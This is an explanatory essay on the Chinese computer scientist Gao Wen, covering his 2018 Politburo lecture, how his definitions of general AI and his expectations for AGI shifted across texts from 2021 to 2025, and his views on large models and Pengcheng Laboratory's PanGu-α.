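# Gao Wen on general AI, computing power and AI risk since his 2018 Politburo lecture

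## Who is Gao Wen, and what is known of his 2018 lecture to the Politburo?

Gao Wen (高文, born 1956) is a Chinese computer scientist who built his career on video coding and computer vision and later advised the Chinese state on artificial intelligence. He is a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, has long taught at Peking University, and after 2018 directed Pengcheng Laboratory, a research institute in Shenzhen that builds large computing clusters for AI. On 31 October 2018 he lectured on AI to the Politburo, the roughly two dozen people who lead the Chinese Communist Party.

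Since then Gao has written repeatedly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do everything a person can do, and about the computing power it requires and the dangers it poses. His writings are one way to find out whether a scientist so close to the Chinese leadership considers AGI near, distant, or a term without a settled meaning. Most of the evidence comes from a paper he wrote with six colleagues in 2021 and two articles he signed alone, in 2023 and 2025. The lecture is harder to use because the official account contains almost nothing about what he said.

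### From video coding to Pengcheng Laboratory

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University outlined Gao's career in its notes to a 2018 Chinese Ministry of Education document. He received a first degree in computer science in 1982, a doctorate in computer applications from Harbin Institute of Technology in 1988 and a second doctorate, in electronics, from the University of Tokyo in 1991. In 1993 he was a visiting scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. From 1996 to 2000 he headed the expert group on intelligent computing in the 863 Program, the state's high-technology research programme. He was then vice president of the University of Science and Technology of China and, later, deputy director of the National Natural Science Foundation, which funds basic research.

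His own research was more practical than the topic of general intelligence. Gao led the workgroup that writes China's standards for video coding, which compresses moving pictures so that they take fewer bits to store and send. Video coding works only if the makers of cameras, phones and televisions agree on a standard. The Greater Bay Area Science Forum's profile *Gao Wen* (2023) describes his research as mainly AI applications and multimedia technology, and credits him with a first prize and two second prizes in the National Technology Invention Awards.

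By the time of the lecture, Gao was already advising the Chinese government on its AI policy. He was a member of the strategic advisory committee that the government formed in 2018 to help carry out its 2017 New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. He was also deputy chief of a Ministry of Education advisory group on AI, with a term from August 2018 to December 2020.

It is less certain which posts Gao still holds in late 2026. His byline in People's Daily in February 2025 gave two titles, member of the Academy of Engineering and director of Pengcheng Laboratory. The evidence for his other posts is older. Peking University called him a Boya Chair Professor in November 2023. In May of that year, the Greater Bay Area Science Forum listed him as a dean at Peking University, leader of the video-coding workgroup, chairman of an alliance of AI companies and institutes, and a deputy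 to the 14th National People's Congress, the national legislature, whose term runs to 2028. The record of his seat on the strategic advisory committee dates from 2018. Academy membership is for life, but his administrative jobs are not, and he turns 70 this year, so a description of him as the laboratory's current director needs a date. The laboratory is still active. Its newest cluster, Pengcheng Cloud Brain III, came first in June 2026 in the IO500, an international ranking of storage performance, as People's Daily Online reported in *Large Facilities "Link" Industry, Universities and Research* (2026).

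### The study session of 31 October 2018

Gao gave the lecture at a "collective study session", a meeting the Politburo holds fairly regularly. An outside academic or a government expert lectures on a chosen subject, the members discuss it, and the General Secretary, Xi Jinping since 2012, gives a speech. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington observes in its introduction to *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Politburo* that the choice of subject can signal which issues the leaders consider important.

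*Xi Jinping Calls for "Healthy Development" of AI*, DigiChina's (2018) translation of the official report, quotes the scholar Yiyi Lu, who wrote in 2007 that leaders use the sessions not only for instruction but also to send signals to lower officials, build consensus among themselves, help carry out policies and improve their own image. Most of these additional purposes depend on publicity for the General Secretary's speech, but none requires publishing the lecture.

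Xinhua, the state news agency, reported that the session was the ninth of that Politburo's term and covered the current state and trends of AI development. Its report describes Gao's lecture in one sentence, saying he "explained the issue and discussed his opinions and suggestions". It adds that the members listened carefully and discussed the matter. The rest of the report, many paragraphs long, is Xi's speech.

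Xi began by calling AI a strategic technology with a "lead goose" effect, meaning that it pulls other fields along behind it, and he tied its development to China's chances in global competition over science and technology. On self-reliance, he asked for more work on basic theory and encouraged scientists to go into the "no man's land" at the frontier. He wanted AI's critical and core technologies to be firmly in China's own hands. The longest part of the speech covered uses of AI in manufacturing, education, medicine, transport, elderly care, city management and public security. He also asked officials at every level to study the technology.

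Xi discussed risk near the end, in two sentences. He called for potential risks to be analyzed and prevented, to protect the people's interests and national security and to ensure that AI is "secure, reliable, and controllable". He then asked for research on the legal, ethical and social problems of AI, and for laws and ethical principles to address them. He did not explain what kinds of risk he had in mind. Neither he nor Xinhua's reporters mentioned general or strong AI in the published account.

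All of the policy language is Xi's, and none of the quoted or paraphrased ideas are attributed to Gao. Gao's suggestions may have influenced the speech Xi gave just after the lecture, but some of the speech's themes are older. Six weeks earlier, on 17 September 2018, Xi had written to the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that AI would improve public services and city management, and he returned to both subjects in his speech on 31 October.

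The brevity is also no evidence of how the Politburo received Gao, because the official report of its next session on AI is just as brief about the lecturer. Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University gave that lecture in April 2025, more than six years after Gao's, and the report, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the Politburo, Xi Jinping Stresses Self-Reliance* (2025), records only that Zheng explained the subject and made suggestions for the work. CSET's introduction to its translation, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo*, notes that this was the first such session on AI since 2018.

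### A lecture from the same autumn with a published text

Another computer-vision scientist, Tan Tieniu, lectured Chinese leaders on AI that autumn, and in his case the text is available. Tan, then deputy secretary-general of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, spoke to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which handles the legislature's business between its yearly full sessions. In November, DigiChina published a translation of his lecture, *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy* (2018).

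Tan directly answered the question that the account of Gao's lecture leaves open. He said AI had made major breakthroughs in specialised tasks such as Go, face recognition and the diagnosis of skin cancer, but general AI was "still in its starting phase" and had a long way to go. He cited a scheme from DARPA, the US military's research agency, that divides AI into rule-based, statistical and more autonomous phases, and said the field was still mostly in the second. Current systems were good at perception and learning but very weak at abstraction and reasoning. Tan saw human-level intelligence in all areas as the field's ultimate goal, but said researchers had to set reasonable goals in stages, and he blamed several past slumps on a failure to do so.

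He also spoke to the legislators about danger. He described an "angel camp", which expects AI to bring a fourth industrial revolution, and a "devil camp", which considers AI more dangerous than nuclear weapons. He told them about a February 2018 report from 14 institutions, including Oxford, Cambridge and OpenAI, on the malicious use of AI. Nothing in Xinhua's account of the Politburo session is nearly as specific.

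It is reasonable to guess that Gao told the Politburo much the same, but Tan's lecture cannot confirm it. The two men worked in the same field, and Gao's 2023 article similarly said that AI's early decades suffered from goals that were too high and links to applications that were too weak. But Tan was addressing a different body, and Gao's article came out five years later, after the arrival of ChatGPT, so it cannot establish what he believed in 2018. Tan's lecture is more useful as a baseline, because it shows that a senior Chinese scientist could tell national leaders in 2018 that general AI had barely begun.

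### Weak AI, strong AI and anquan

Tan's distinction between specialised and general AI is close to the one Chinese writers usually draw between weak AI (弱人工智能) and strong AI (强人工智能). Weak AI is built for one task or a narrow set of tasks, such as recognising faces. Strong AI would match or exceed human ability in all areas. Gao mostly treats "strong AI" as another name for AGI, although his 2023 article also uses a separate term for systems that handle many tasks without reaching human level in all of them.

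Chinese researchers disagree about what separates strong AI from weak AI. *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), which Gao co-wrote, first distinguishes them by the number of systems needed: strong AI can handle every sort of intelligent behaviour with one system, while weak AI needs a new one for each. It then adds consciousness and a set of values to the description of strong AI. For Zhou Zhihua, a computer scientist and vice president of Nanjing University, consciousness is the only difference. In a talk summarised in the *Digest of the 2026 University Forum on General AI Education* (2026), he warned teachers against the intuition that AI comes closer to strong AI as it grows more capable. On his definition, a program could outperform people at a great many tasks and still be weak AI. Gao's own 2023 definition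 is based on ability and does not require awareness, so he can describe more capable systems as progress towards strong AI, which Zhou would not.

The other word that is hard to translate is *anquan* (安全), which means both safety (protection against accidents) and security (protection against attack). The English title of the 2021 paper has "security risks", but its examples include a safety failure, in which a European rocket was lost because a number was too large for the hardware, as well as a security failure, in which hackers steal personal data. *Anquan* is also the word translated as "secure" in Xi's demand that AI be "secure, reliable, and controllable". A reader who knows only the English could take him to mean only defence against hackers and foreign powers, but the Chinese word also covers protection against accidents.

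"Controllable" can also be misread. In the stock phrase "autonomous and controllable" (自主可控), it means that China can make and run the technology without foreign suppliers, not that people can control an AI system. The title of the project that produced the 2021 paper uses both terms, describing a study of strategy for the *anquan* and the "autonomous and controllable" development of new-generation AI.

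### Who wrote the three main texts, and for whom

That project, number 2019-ZD-01, was a consulting project of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, and the paper appeared in the academy's policy journal (中国工程科学). Its readers would have been engineers and research planners. The paper ends with recommendations for Chinese policy on AGI. Its seven authors are Liu Yuqing, Zhang Yuhuai, Duan Peiqi, Shi Boxin, Yu Zhaofei, Huang Tiejun and Gao, who is listed last.

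Gao is listed last on the 2021 paper, a place that often goes to the senior member of a group, who may have supervised the work without writing much of it. The references suggest that Huang Tiejun had more influence on the paper, since Liu and colleagues cite works by Huang four times and nothing by Gao. They also treat machines modelled closely on the brain as a basic route to AGI, and CSET lists brain-inspired computing among Huang's research interests but not among Gao's. Early in 2018 Zhou Zhihua published a short article in the magazine of the China Computer Federation advising against active research on strong AI, and Huang replied in the next issue that humanity could not stop at weak AI. The 2021 paper cites both articles.

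But Gao and Huang had worked together for a long time. Huang was secretary-general of the video-coding workgroup that Gao led and of the industry alliance that Gao chaired, and both men were at Peking University. Gao almost certainly knew what was in a paper on this subject that he signed with his closest colleague. He was probably willing to put his name to its argument, though its particular forecasts and phrases may well be Huang's or those of the younger authors. It is much safer to attribute an idea from the paper to Gao when he repeated it in something he signed alone, as he did in 2023 with the idea that AGI could threaten human survival.

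That second text, 人工智能前沿技术和高质量发展解析 ("An analysis of frontier AI technology and high-quality development"), has Gao as its only author. This long article covers the history of AI, China's strengths and weaknesses, and eight groups of policy recommendations. Where it was first published is unclear, since the copy in circulation is a reprint in a bulletin for political study. Gao refers to the government's July 2023 rules on generative AI, and the bulletin prints the article beside news from early December, so he must have finished it in the second half of that year. The slogans in its section headings and its deference to Politburo decisions suggest that he was writing for officials.

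The long article is easy to confuse with one that Gao wrote in the same months for Study Times, the newspaper of the Central Party School, which trains senior officials. Peking University summarised the Study Times piece in November 2023. In both articles, Gao lists policy support, plentiful data, varied applications and young talent as China's advantages. But according to the PKU News summary, *Gao Wen* (2023), the Study Times piece also praises the early work of Wang Hao and Wu Wenjun on proving theorems by machine, and names quantum computing as a possible source of the next breakthrough. The long article doesn't mention the two mathematicians or quantum computing. The articles are probably separate texts that draw on the same material, although a journalist's summary is weak evidence for the wording of the original.

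The third text appeared on page 9 of People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, on 24 February 2025. The newsletter Sinocism translated it as *Seizing the Historic Opportunity for the Development of Artificial Intelligence*. Of the three texts, it has the widest readership and was written with the least freedom. The paper ran it in a series on the study of Xi Jinping Thought, under a subtitle about deeply comprehending Xi's "important expositions" on AI. By May, at least one university had listed it as optional reading for the political study of its staff and students.

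Gao's task in such a series was to explain what Xi had said, and his article repeats several phrases that Xi used at the 2018 session, only some of them in quotation marks. For example, Xi's statement that AI is an "important strategic handhold" for winning the initiative in global competition reads as Gao's own. Other sentences, including one about the world's move from weak to strong AI, come unchanged from Gao's 2023 article. These are the better guide to his opinions, because he had already published them under his own name outside a series devoted to Xi's thought.

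## What does he mean by general AI, and does he think it is near?

Gao gives no date or probability for AGI in any of his three main texts. He does say how far AI has progressed toward AGI, but what those statements mean depends on his definition, which changed. In 2021 he and his co-authors described general AI as a conscious machine with values of its own. In 2023 he described it as a machine that can do everything a person can, and he used a separate name for systems that can do many things but not everything. In People's Daily in 2025 he used one broad term for general AI without defining it.

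### The conscious machine of 2021

The 2021 paper has "strong AI" in its Chinese title and "artificial general intelligence" in its English one. The Chinese abstract puts "AGI" in brackets after "strong AI", so Liu and colleagues evidently mean the same thing by both terms.

Under their definition, a single AGI system would cover every kind of intelligent behaviour. They add that improving narrow algorithms without changing the system as a whole cannot produce AGI. For example, improving a face-recognition program and a German translation program would not enable either to do the other's job.

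To get further, they wanted researchers to study how the brain works and model AGI on it. They also recommended meta-learning, or learning how to learn, in which a system uses its experience of earlier tasks to solve new ones. They said AI at the time generally had to learn each new task from scratch, which was slow and made it inflexible.

More unusually, AGI as defined in the 2021 paper has a worldview as well as consciousness and values, and it may have biological instincts. It might look like a human being and share our way of life, or it might look completely different and live in its own way. Its morals and reasoning could also be like ours or foreign to us. Liu and colleagues call the foreign kind a "machine with a soul".

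It is not clear whether they consider consciousness a strict requirement. The introduction includes it in the concept of AGI, but they later discuss what AGI will be able to do "once it achieves consciousness", which makes sense only if AGI can exist without it at first. They also admit that nobody knows how a machine would develop a consciousness like ours. If consciousness is required, no one can tell whether a given machine meets the definition. If AGI may develop it later, the definition depends on breadth of ability, and a single model that can write, translate and program already has a good deal of that.

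The paper does not discuss language models, although Gao later dated their rise to 2018. Their success challenges the paper's claim about narrow algorithms. They began as programs for predicting text, arguably a narrow task, and became general as developers enlarged them and trained them on more data. Liu and colleagues could reply that these developers did change the whole system. They could also reply that the result is still not AGI, a position Gao himself took in 2023.

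### GAI and AGI in the 2023 article

Gao opens the 2023 article by defining AI as machine intelligence, including perception, cognition and action, that is comparable to human intelligence or exceeds it. He divides AI by ability into general and specialised AI, which he also calls strong and weak AI.

He then explains that people understand "general AI" (通用人工智能) in two ways. The media and the public use it for AI that can handle many tasks, which Gao calls General Artificial Intelligence, or GAI, in English. Specialists use it for AI that reaches human level in every respect, adapts by itself to challenges from its environment and completes every task that people can complete. Gao calls this Artificial General Intelligence, or AGI, in English and changes the order of the Chinese words to 人工通用智能.

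According to Gao, large models have reached GAI and marked the beginning of general AI, but true AGI has not yet been achieved. Developers train these models on enormous amounts of unlabelled data, after which the models can adapt to a range of tasks.

Gao's new definition is looser because it drops consciousness and values. It is also stricter, because the 2021 paper required many kinds of intelligent behaviour without saying how good the system had to be at each, and Gao now requires human level in all of them. He does not explain the change. ChatGPT may have made it necessary, since a definition that did not separate ChatGPT from human-level AI would have been of little use to officials in 2023. The consciousness requirement may also have been his co-authors' idea rather than his own.

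Large models don't fit easily into the old division between weak and strong AI. Gao says AI systems were weak for a long time because people built each one for a particular purpose. Large models are no longer built that way, but they are not AGI either, so GAI lies somewhere between weak and strong AI. Zhou Zhihua's definition depends on consciousness alone, so it has no category in between.

The difference between GAI and AGI also matters for reading Chinese policy. In April 2023 a Politburo meeting called on officials to take the development of general AI seriously, using the term 通用人工智能, which Gao says people understand in two ways. An English translation that uses "AGI" here makes it sound as if the Politburo had asked for human-level machines. Gao cites the meeting in the 2023 article, and most of the research he recommends there is about large models: the principles behind them, cheaper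 ways to train and run them, and new versions that work with video or control a physical body. He also describes China's July 2023 rules on generative AI as a lead in regulating general AI. He must mean GAI, because he says AGI did not yet exist.

But Gao does not always keep to his distinction. He introduces "general AI" as a synonym for strong AI, then applies it to chatbots. Readers can tell which he means only from the English abbreviations or, where he leaves them out, from the context.

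His Study Times piece from the same months seems to have used only two categories. In the PKU News summary, general AI matches or exceeds human abilities and specialised AI excels at specific tasks. The journalist may have left out the intermediate category. If not, Gao was using both a two-way and a three-way split at about the same time, for readers who were mostly officials in both cases.

### One undefined term in 2025

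In his People's Daily article of February 2025, Gao used neither GAI nor AGI, writing 通用人工智能 throughout. He repeated that large models had raised the curtain on general AI, but left out the sentence about true AGI. He also wrote that pre-trained models such as ChatGPT, Sora and DeepSeek had moved AI from perception to cognition, from analysis to generation, and from the specialised to the general.

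Gao believes that general AI has arrived in the loose sense of GAI, and had said so in 2023, but he gives no sign of believing that AGI has arrived. Someone who read only this article could miss that distinction. Later in the article he still puts the effects of strong AI in the longer-term future, and he calls large models the main direction for developing general AI in the foreseeable future, which implies that much of the development is still to come. The missing sentence was probably left out because a newspaper article explaining Xi's statements to a wide readership is a poor place to discuss terminology.

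### ChatGPT measured against the definitions

Gao's main example of a large model, ChatGPT, shows how much the definitions differ. In the 2023 article, he says it can hold long, fluent conversations, produce good writing of almost any kind and do many tasks that call for creative thought.

That is enough to count as GAI in Gao's sense. He never says how many tasks a system must handle, or how well, so any more capable successor also counts.

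A system is not AGI in Gao's sense if there is even one human task it cannot do. ChatGPT does not qualify because it is software and cannot bathe a patient or mend a roof. Gao cannot easily dismiss physical work as having little to do with intelligence, because he includes action in his definition of AI. He also lists embodiment, meaning a body with which a system can interact with its environment, among the general abilities that large models are still acquiring.

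A perfect score on a benchmark would not change this, because any benchmark tests only some skills. Nobody can list everything people do, so a tester can show that a system falls short of Gao's standard but can hardly show that it meets it. Long after machines had overtaken people at most kinds of work, he could still say that AGI had not arrived. It is also unclear whom he would compare the machine with, since no single person can do every human task. He probably means the abilities of people as a whole, which is a much higher standard than any one person's abilities.

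The 2021 condition is harder to test because there is no benchmark for consciousness. Solving a hard problem is evidence of some kind of reasoning, but a model could give the same answer whether or not it had experiences. Liu and colleagues don't propose a test for consciousness. So ChatGPT is GAI but fails the 2023 definition of AGI, and nobody can currently tell whether it meets the 2021 definition.

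### The 20 years in the 2021 paper

The three texts give only one timeframe related to the arrival of AGI, and it applies to an earlier step, the analysis of brains. Liu and colleagues write that within the next 20 years, so by about 2041, researchers may be able to analyse human and animal brains in more detail than today's artificial neural networks reflect. Engineers could then use the results to design a new kind of neural network. A neurocomputer, a machine in which spikes carry the signals, could be built on that design and become the hardware for AGI.

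The 20 years apply only to the analysis of the brain, so the paper does not forecast AGI by 2041. The authors put no date on the design, the neurocomputer or AGI itself, and they say only that the neurocomputer "could" serve the purpose. If this were the only route, AGI might come long after 2041, but they call it one of the basic routes, so another might be quicker.

Other passages about the future have no dates either. The authors describe a critical point at which computers become able to design intelligence by themselves. They also think that reproducing the way people acquire their values would require simulating an entire brain, and that scientists would first have to scan a brain in great detail and translate the scan into a working model.

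In the introduction, Liu and colleagues list other people's forecasts and opinions from the scientific debate without choosing between them. One is that the basic methods of existing AI are flawed and true AI is very far off. Another is that autonomous intelligence will take several decades because the fundamental problems are still mathematical. The list also includes both sides of the exchange between Zhou and Huang over whether to pursue strong AI at all. Liu and colleagues conclude only that AGI brings risks and opportunities and that researchers therefore need safeguards and codes of conduct.

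In the Chinese abstract, they call for thorough preparation for an "unknown" era of strong AI. They clearly thought AGI was possible, but nothing in the paper suggests they expected it soon.

### On the eve of "AGI"

Gao came closest to a forecast in the 2023 article. He writes that, as the path towards general intelligence becomes clearer, the world is on the eve of "AGI" (quasi-strong AI) and in a state of uncertainty. A quick reader might think he is announcing that human-level AI is about to arrive.

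The wording is odd, though. Elsewhere in the article Gao writes AGI without quotation marks, after its full Chinese name. Here he puts it in quotation marks and adds the gloss 准强人工智能, which does not agree with his own definition of AGI as strong AI. The gloss puts 准 before the Chinese for "strong AI", and this prefix means "quasi-" or "almost", or sometimes "prospective", as in the Chinese for a mother-to-be.

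Gao may have used "AGI" in quotation marks to mean what other people were calling AGI in 2023, when ChatGPT had made it a popular topic. In that case, he expected a system much more capable than the large models of the time but still short of human level in some respects. Or he may have meant real AGI and added "quasi-strong AI" out of caution, perhaps because "strong AI" sounded too bold for an article addressed to officials. The first explanation fits the text better, since it accounts for both the quotation marks and the prefix "quasi-". But the question remains open, because Gao never defines quasi-strong AI or uses the term again in the article, and he does not say how it differs from GAI.

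He says the situation is uncertain because large models are hard to predict, and researchers have made progress with them mostly by experience, without understanding how the models' intelligence arises. This view gives him a good reason not to name a year, since researchers who don't know why existing models acquired their abilities can't calculate when the missing ones will appear.

Still, Gao treats AGI as possible. He warns that its arrival may endanger human survival, and he asks for research on how to control it. He probably would not have asked officials for this research in 2023 if he thought AGI was impossible or centuries away.

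### From weak to strong AI

In both 2023 and 2025 Gao wrote that global AI development was passing from weak to strong AI. The sentence may well be older than ChatGPT, so it does not show that the new models led him to expect strong AI sooner.

In the 2023 article it comes at the end of a survey of other countries' AI strategies, parts of which were years out of date. For example, Gao reports that the US Congress has proposed an AI security commission. He probably means the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which was created in 2018, according to the 2021 paper he co-signed. The latest American defence budget he mentions is the proposal for the 2021 fiscal year, which began in October 2020. Some other figures are newer, including one for American spending in 2022, so Gao seems to have partly updated a text that was several years old.

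The survey's vocabulary supports this, since it uses only the older terms, weak and strong AI, whereas Gao distinguishes between GAI and AGI when he discusses ChatGPT. The sentence about the transition is also next to a prediction, unrelated to large models, that AI combined with fast mobile internet will become the basic setting of social life.

Gao could have added the sentence while revising the article, so this does not prove that the sentence is old. The remark about the commission would fit a draft from around 2018, the year of the Politburo lecture, but nothing connects the passage with the lecture. If Gao wrote the sentence before ChatGPT's release, he already believed that the transition had begun, so his repeating it later is weak evidence that ChatGPT or DeepSeek changed his mind.

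Even if Gao wrote the phrase "passing from weak to strong" in 2023, it gives little indication of when AGI will arrive, because a transition can take three years or fifty. He had already said that large models go beyond specialised AI but fall short of AGI, and the phrase fairly describes that position.

The next passage in both articles, from 2023 and 2025, suggests that he did not expect strong AI soon. He places it in the "longer-term future", when it will have disruptive effects on everything and the country that achieves the breakthrough first will control how things develop from there. In the 2025 article he adds that strong AI will drive "new quality productive forces", a Party slogan for growth based on advanced technology, but he does not predict the breakthrough any sooner.

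Gao says less about timing in the 2025 article than in the earlier one. He no longer mentions the eve of "AGI", quasi-strong AI or the state of uncertainty. Models had improved considerably in the meantime, and he names DeepSeek as an example. If he had been expecting AGI soon since 2023, the 2025 article would have been a natural place to say that it was closer. He may have left the subject out because of the series he was writing for, so the omission does not show that he had become more sceptical, but there is no sign that he had become more confident.

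In the Study Times piece, as summarized by PKU News, Gao imagined AI as the core technology of the next century. He named neuromorphic computing, which imitates how efficiently people process information, as a possible breakthrough on the way to large-scale or cognitive AI. This resembles the neurocomputer of the 2021 paper, so he had not given up on brain-like machines when large models succeeded. If he thought cognitive AI might need a new kind of computer, he can hardly have been sure that existing computers would produce AGI within a few years. However, the summary presents neuromorphic computing as a help, not as a requirement for AGI.

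Gao does give dates for other things. In the 2023 article he repeats the government's target for China to reach a world-leading level in AI by 2030, and he expects his laboratory's next computing cluster in 2025. The 2030 target concerns China's position relative to other countries, so China could meet it even if no one had built AGI.

### Near, distant or undefined?

The case that Gao considers AGI near depends heavily on one sentence from a 2023 article, in which he wrote of an "eve" but put "AGI" in quotation marks and described it as quasi-strong. His remark that the path to general intelligence is becoming clearer also supports it, as does his request for research on controlling AGI, which suggests that the work cannot wait. But in the 2023 article he also says that true AGI has not been reached and leaves the effects of strong AI to the longer-term future. Talk of an eve also helped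 him persuade officials that China must not fall behind, which was the article's purpose, and he did not repeat the phrase in 2025.

The phrase "longer-term future" is the best evidence that Gao considers AGI distant, because he used it twice under his own name, more than a year apart. His strict definition also supports this reading, since a machine that can do everything people can, including physical work, is much further away than one that can pass their exams. In his history of the field, he blames the setbacks of AI's early decades partly on goals that were too high, and people about to promise human-level machines don't usually say that. But "longer-term" is vague. Gao contrasts it with a future of AI and fast mobile internet that was already close, so it could mean ten years as easily as fifty. He never says that AGI is far off, although the 2021 paper quoted people who did, and Tan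 Tieniu had told legislators in 2018 that general AI had a long way to go.

Gao's 2023 definition of AGI is quite precise. He judged the best models of the day against it and concluded that they did not meet it, which he could not have done if the term meant nothing definite to him. Still, there is some support for the view that AGI has no settled meaning for him. He included consciousness in AGI in 2021 but not in 2023, he uses "general AI" for both chatbots and human-level machines, and he does not define quasi-strong AI. In 2025 he did not define his terms.

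Gao does not commit to calling general AI near or distant, though the three texts fit "distant" better. In his clearest statement, he describes AGI as a definite goal that large models have brought closer but not reached, and he gives no date. He has not defined what lies between today's models and that goal, including the "quasi-strong" AI that he said was about to arrive. The most recent of the three texts appeared in February 2025, and he may have changed his mind since then.

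## What does he think large models can do?

Gao thinks large models can already handle many kinds of tasks, and he expects them to move beyond language into images, video and robots. He never claims in his three main texts that they will become AGI. Most of his account is in the 2023 article, and he added to it in 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheaply trained model that anyone could download.

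### What makes a model large

In the 2023 article, Gao describes large models as the product of big data, big computing power and strong algorithms. He says they have at least three traits. They have at least ten billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. They show "emergence", meaning they develop new abilities nobody expected. They are also general, so one model can solve many kinds of problems.

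Gao calls emergence the most important new property in almost 70 years of AI, and his history of the field explains why. Early researchers tried to imitate human reasoning with logic, and their successors turned expert knowledge into rules. With deep learning, he writes, the field stopped trying to "make" intelligence and began to let machines acquire it from data. Unlike people who write rules by hand, people who train a model on billions of sentences only find out afterwards what it has learned.

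Emergence is harder to establish than a parameter count, because an ability that one person finds unexpected may not surprise another. Gao doesn't say how a tester would decide whether an ability is emergent, or why he draws the line at ten billion parameters.

### Why ChatGPT works so well

Gao gives five reasons for ChatGPT's performance:

- OpenAI trained it on a huge amount of text, mainly from the internet, from which it picked up knowledge and patterns of language.
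- It uses the Transformer, a neural network design with a mechanism called self-attention. For each word, the network calculates how strongly every other word in the passage bears on it, so it can connect a pronoun with a name many sentences earlier.
- It learned many tasks together, which made it better at tasks it had not seen.
- Its developers then fine-tuned it, training it further on particular tasks and fields.
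- They also used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for better answers, to bring its replies closer to what people are used to.

The list leaves out the task developers first train such models to do, which is to predict the next piece of text. The omission is strange because that task may explain much of the models' generality. A program that has to guess the next word in a legal judgment, a recipe and a proof needs to pick up something about law, cooking and mathematics.

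The five reasons also don't explain why a particular ability appears at a particular size, which fits Gao's admission that nobody yet understands how the models' intelligence arises. He cites no experiment in which researchers removed one of these factors and measured the loss in ability.

He is more confident about the direction of progress. In 2023 he wrote that large models were quickly adding sight, hearing and action to language, and that they would gradually enter the physical world and start the next wave of AI. By 2025 he said this was already under way, and that embodied systems and agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) were developing rapidly.

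### Chinese models in 2023

Gao reports that China had released 79 large models by May 2023, most of them language models, and that China and the United States together had produced more than 80% of the world's total. He takes the international comparison from the Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China, which put China second. The number of releases is a poor measure of quality, and Gao does not treat it as one. He describes the United States as leading, with China following closely. He writes that OpenAI's GPT series and Google's PaLM 2 were ahead in language, and that the models of Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and others were still some way behind the best foreign ones. He expected the gap to narrow as more developers published their models for others to build on.

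He was more hopeful about models that work with images or with several kinds of data, where he thought China could catch up. His examples include Painter, which handles various visual tasks, and SegGPT, which picks out any object in a picture after a visual prompt. He ranks SegGPT with a similar model from Meta. He also names Emu, which handles text, images and video and which he says outperformed DeepMind's Flamingo. All three come from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), whose chairman is now Gao's long-time colleague Huang Tiejun. Gao's only other example is a model from the Chinese Academy of Sciences that combines text, images and sound. He may well have been right about these models, but a few successes, mostly from one friendly institute, are weak evidence for a forecast about a whole country.

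Gao is more specific about China's weaknesses. He says most of the main algorithms and core techniques for building, training, adjusting and running large models came from the United States. Chinese researchers were publishing many highly cited papers, but most major theoretical advances still came from the West. China also had no general-purpose open-source platform with international influence.

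Gao complains that China has a great deal of data but can't use much of it. Books and journals are under copyright, internet companies keep their data to themselves, and much of the rest is of poor quality. Chinese developers therefore relied mainly on international open data sets. Less than 5% of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, is in Chinese, and Gao says a model trained on such material naturally has "English thinking". He does not test this claim. It could mean that the model contains more information about Boston than about Chengdu, which is very plausible. It could also mean that the model reasons differently in some deeper way, which would need evidence.

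### The figure of 60%

Gao writes that in the era of large models, data has an influence of more than about 60% on a model's intelligence. He gives no source or calculation for the figure.

He may mean that data matters more than computing power and algorithms combined. It is hard to take the number more literally than that, because the three work together. A model learns nothing without data and can't be trained without computing power, so the credit can't be divided into separate shares.

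A percentage would make more sense if it described differences between models. Someone could compare a hundred models and find that differences in their training data accounted for 60% of the variation in their test scores. But that figure would depend on which models were compared. If they were all trained on the same data, the share due to data would be zero.

Researchers can also change the data and keep everything else the same. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025) did this at Tsinghua University and Gao's Pengcheng Laboratory, as described in *PCMind-2.1-Kaiyuan-2B Technical Report*. They sorted the documents in public data sets by quality score, took slices from different points in the ranking, and trained the same small model separately on each slice. For one set of English web pages, models trained on the top slice and on a slice 60% of the way down differed by 2% on MMLU, a broad test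 of academic knowledge, and by 8% on ARC-Easy, a set of simple science questions. On two tests of common sense, models trained on data with higher quality scores sometimes did worse.

The effect of data therefore varies from one test to another, and no single percentage could describe it. This doesn't show that Gao overrates data, since even the lower slices came from a collection that others had already cleaned. His figure is best read as an expert's rough impression. In the article, he uses it to support a request that officials get publishers, libraries, archives and internet platforms to open their holdings to AI developers, which would be just as reasonable without a number.

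### The laboratory's own models

Pengcheng Laboratory had run into the shortage of Chinese text before Gao described it. In 2021 it helped build PanGu-α, a Chinese answer to OpenAI's GPT-3. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, was trained mostly on English and was available only through OpenAI's restricted service. In *PanGu-α*, Zeng, Ren and colleagues (2021) describe three versions, with 2.6 billion, 13 billion and 207 billion parameters. They believed the largest was the biggest Chinese language model at the time.

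The team trained all three to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. In mathematical terms, training adjusts the parameters θ to make this sum as large as possible:

L = Σ log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁; θ)

Here p is the probability the model assigns to the actual next token, xₙ, given all the earlier ones. The sum is close to zero when these probabilities are high and a large negative number when they are often low.

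Zeng and colleagues cut nearly 80 terabytes of raw data to 1.1 terabytes of training text. They removed advertisements, duplicates, web pages with too few Chinese characters, and any document containing more than three words from a list of 724 "sensitive" words. Common Crawl supplied the largest share, so even a model made for Chinese users depended on the kind of international archive that Gao later complained about.

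The larger versions predicted text better. The team also tested the two smaller versions on Chinese tasks, such as reading comprehension and common-sense reasoning, with few or no examples to learn from. The 13-billion-parameter version, which is above Gao's ten-billion threshold, generally did better than the other, which is below it. Zeng and colleagues report a general improvement with size, which is less dramatic than the unexpected new abilities in Gao's definition. Two models are too few to show whether anything special happens at that threshold, and the team did not run these tests on the largest version.

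In the 2023 article, Gao lists another of his laboratory's models, Pengcheng Mind (鹏城·脑海), among the main Chinese language models. He includes it in the group that trailed the best foreign models and does not give its size or test results.

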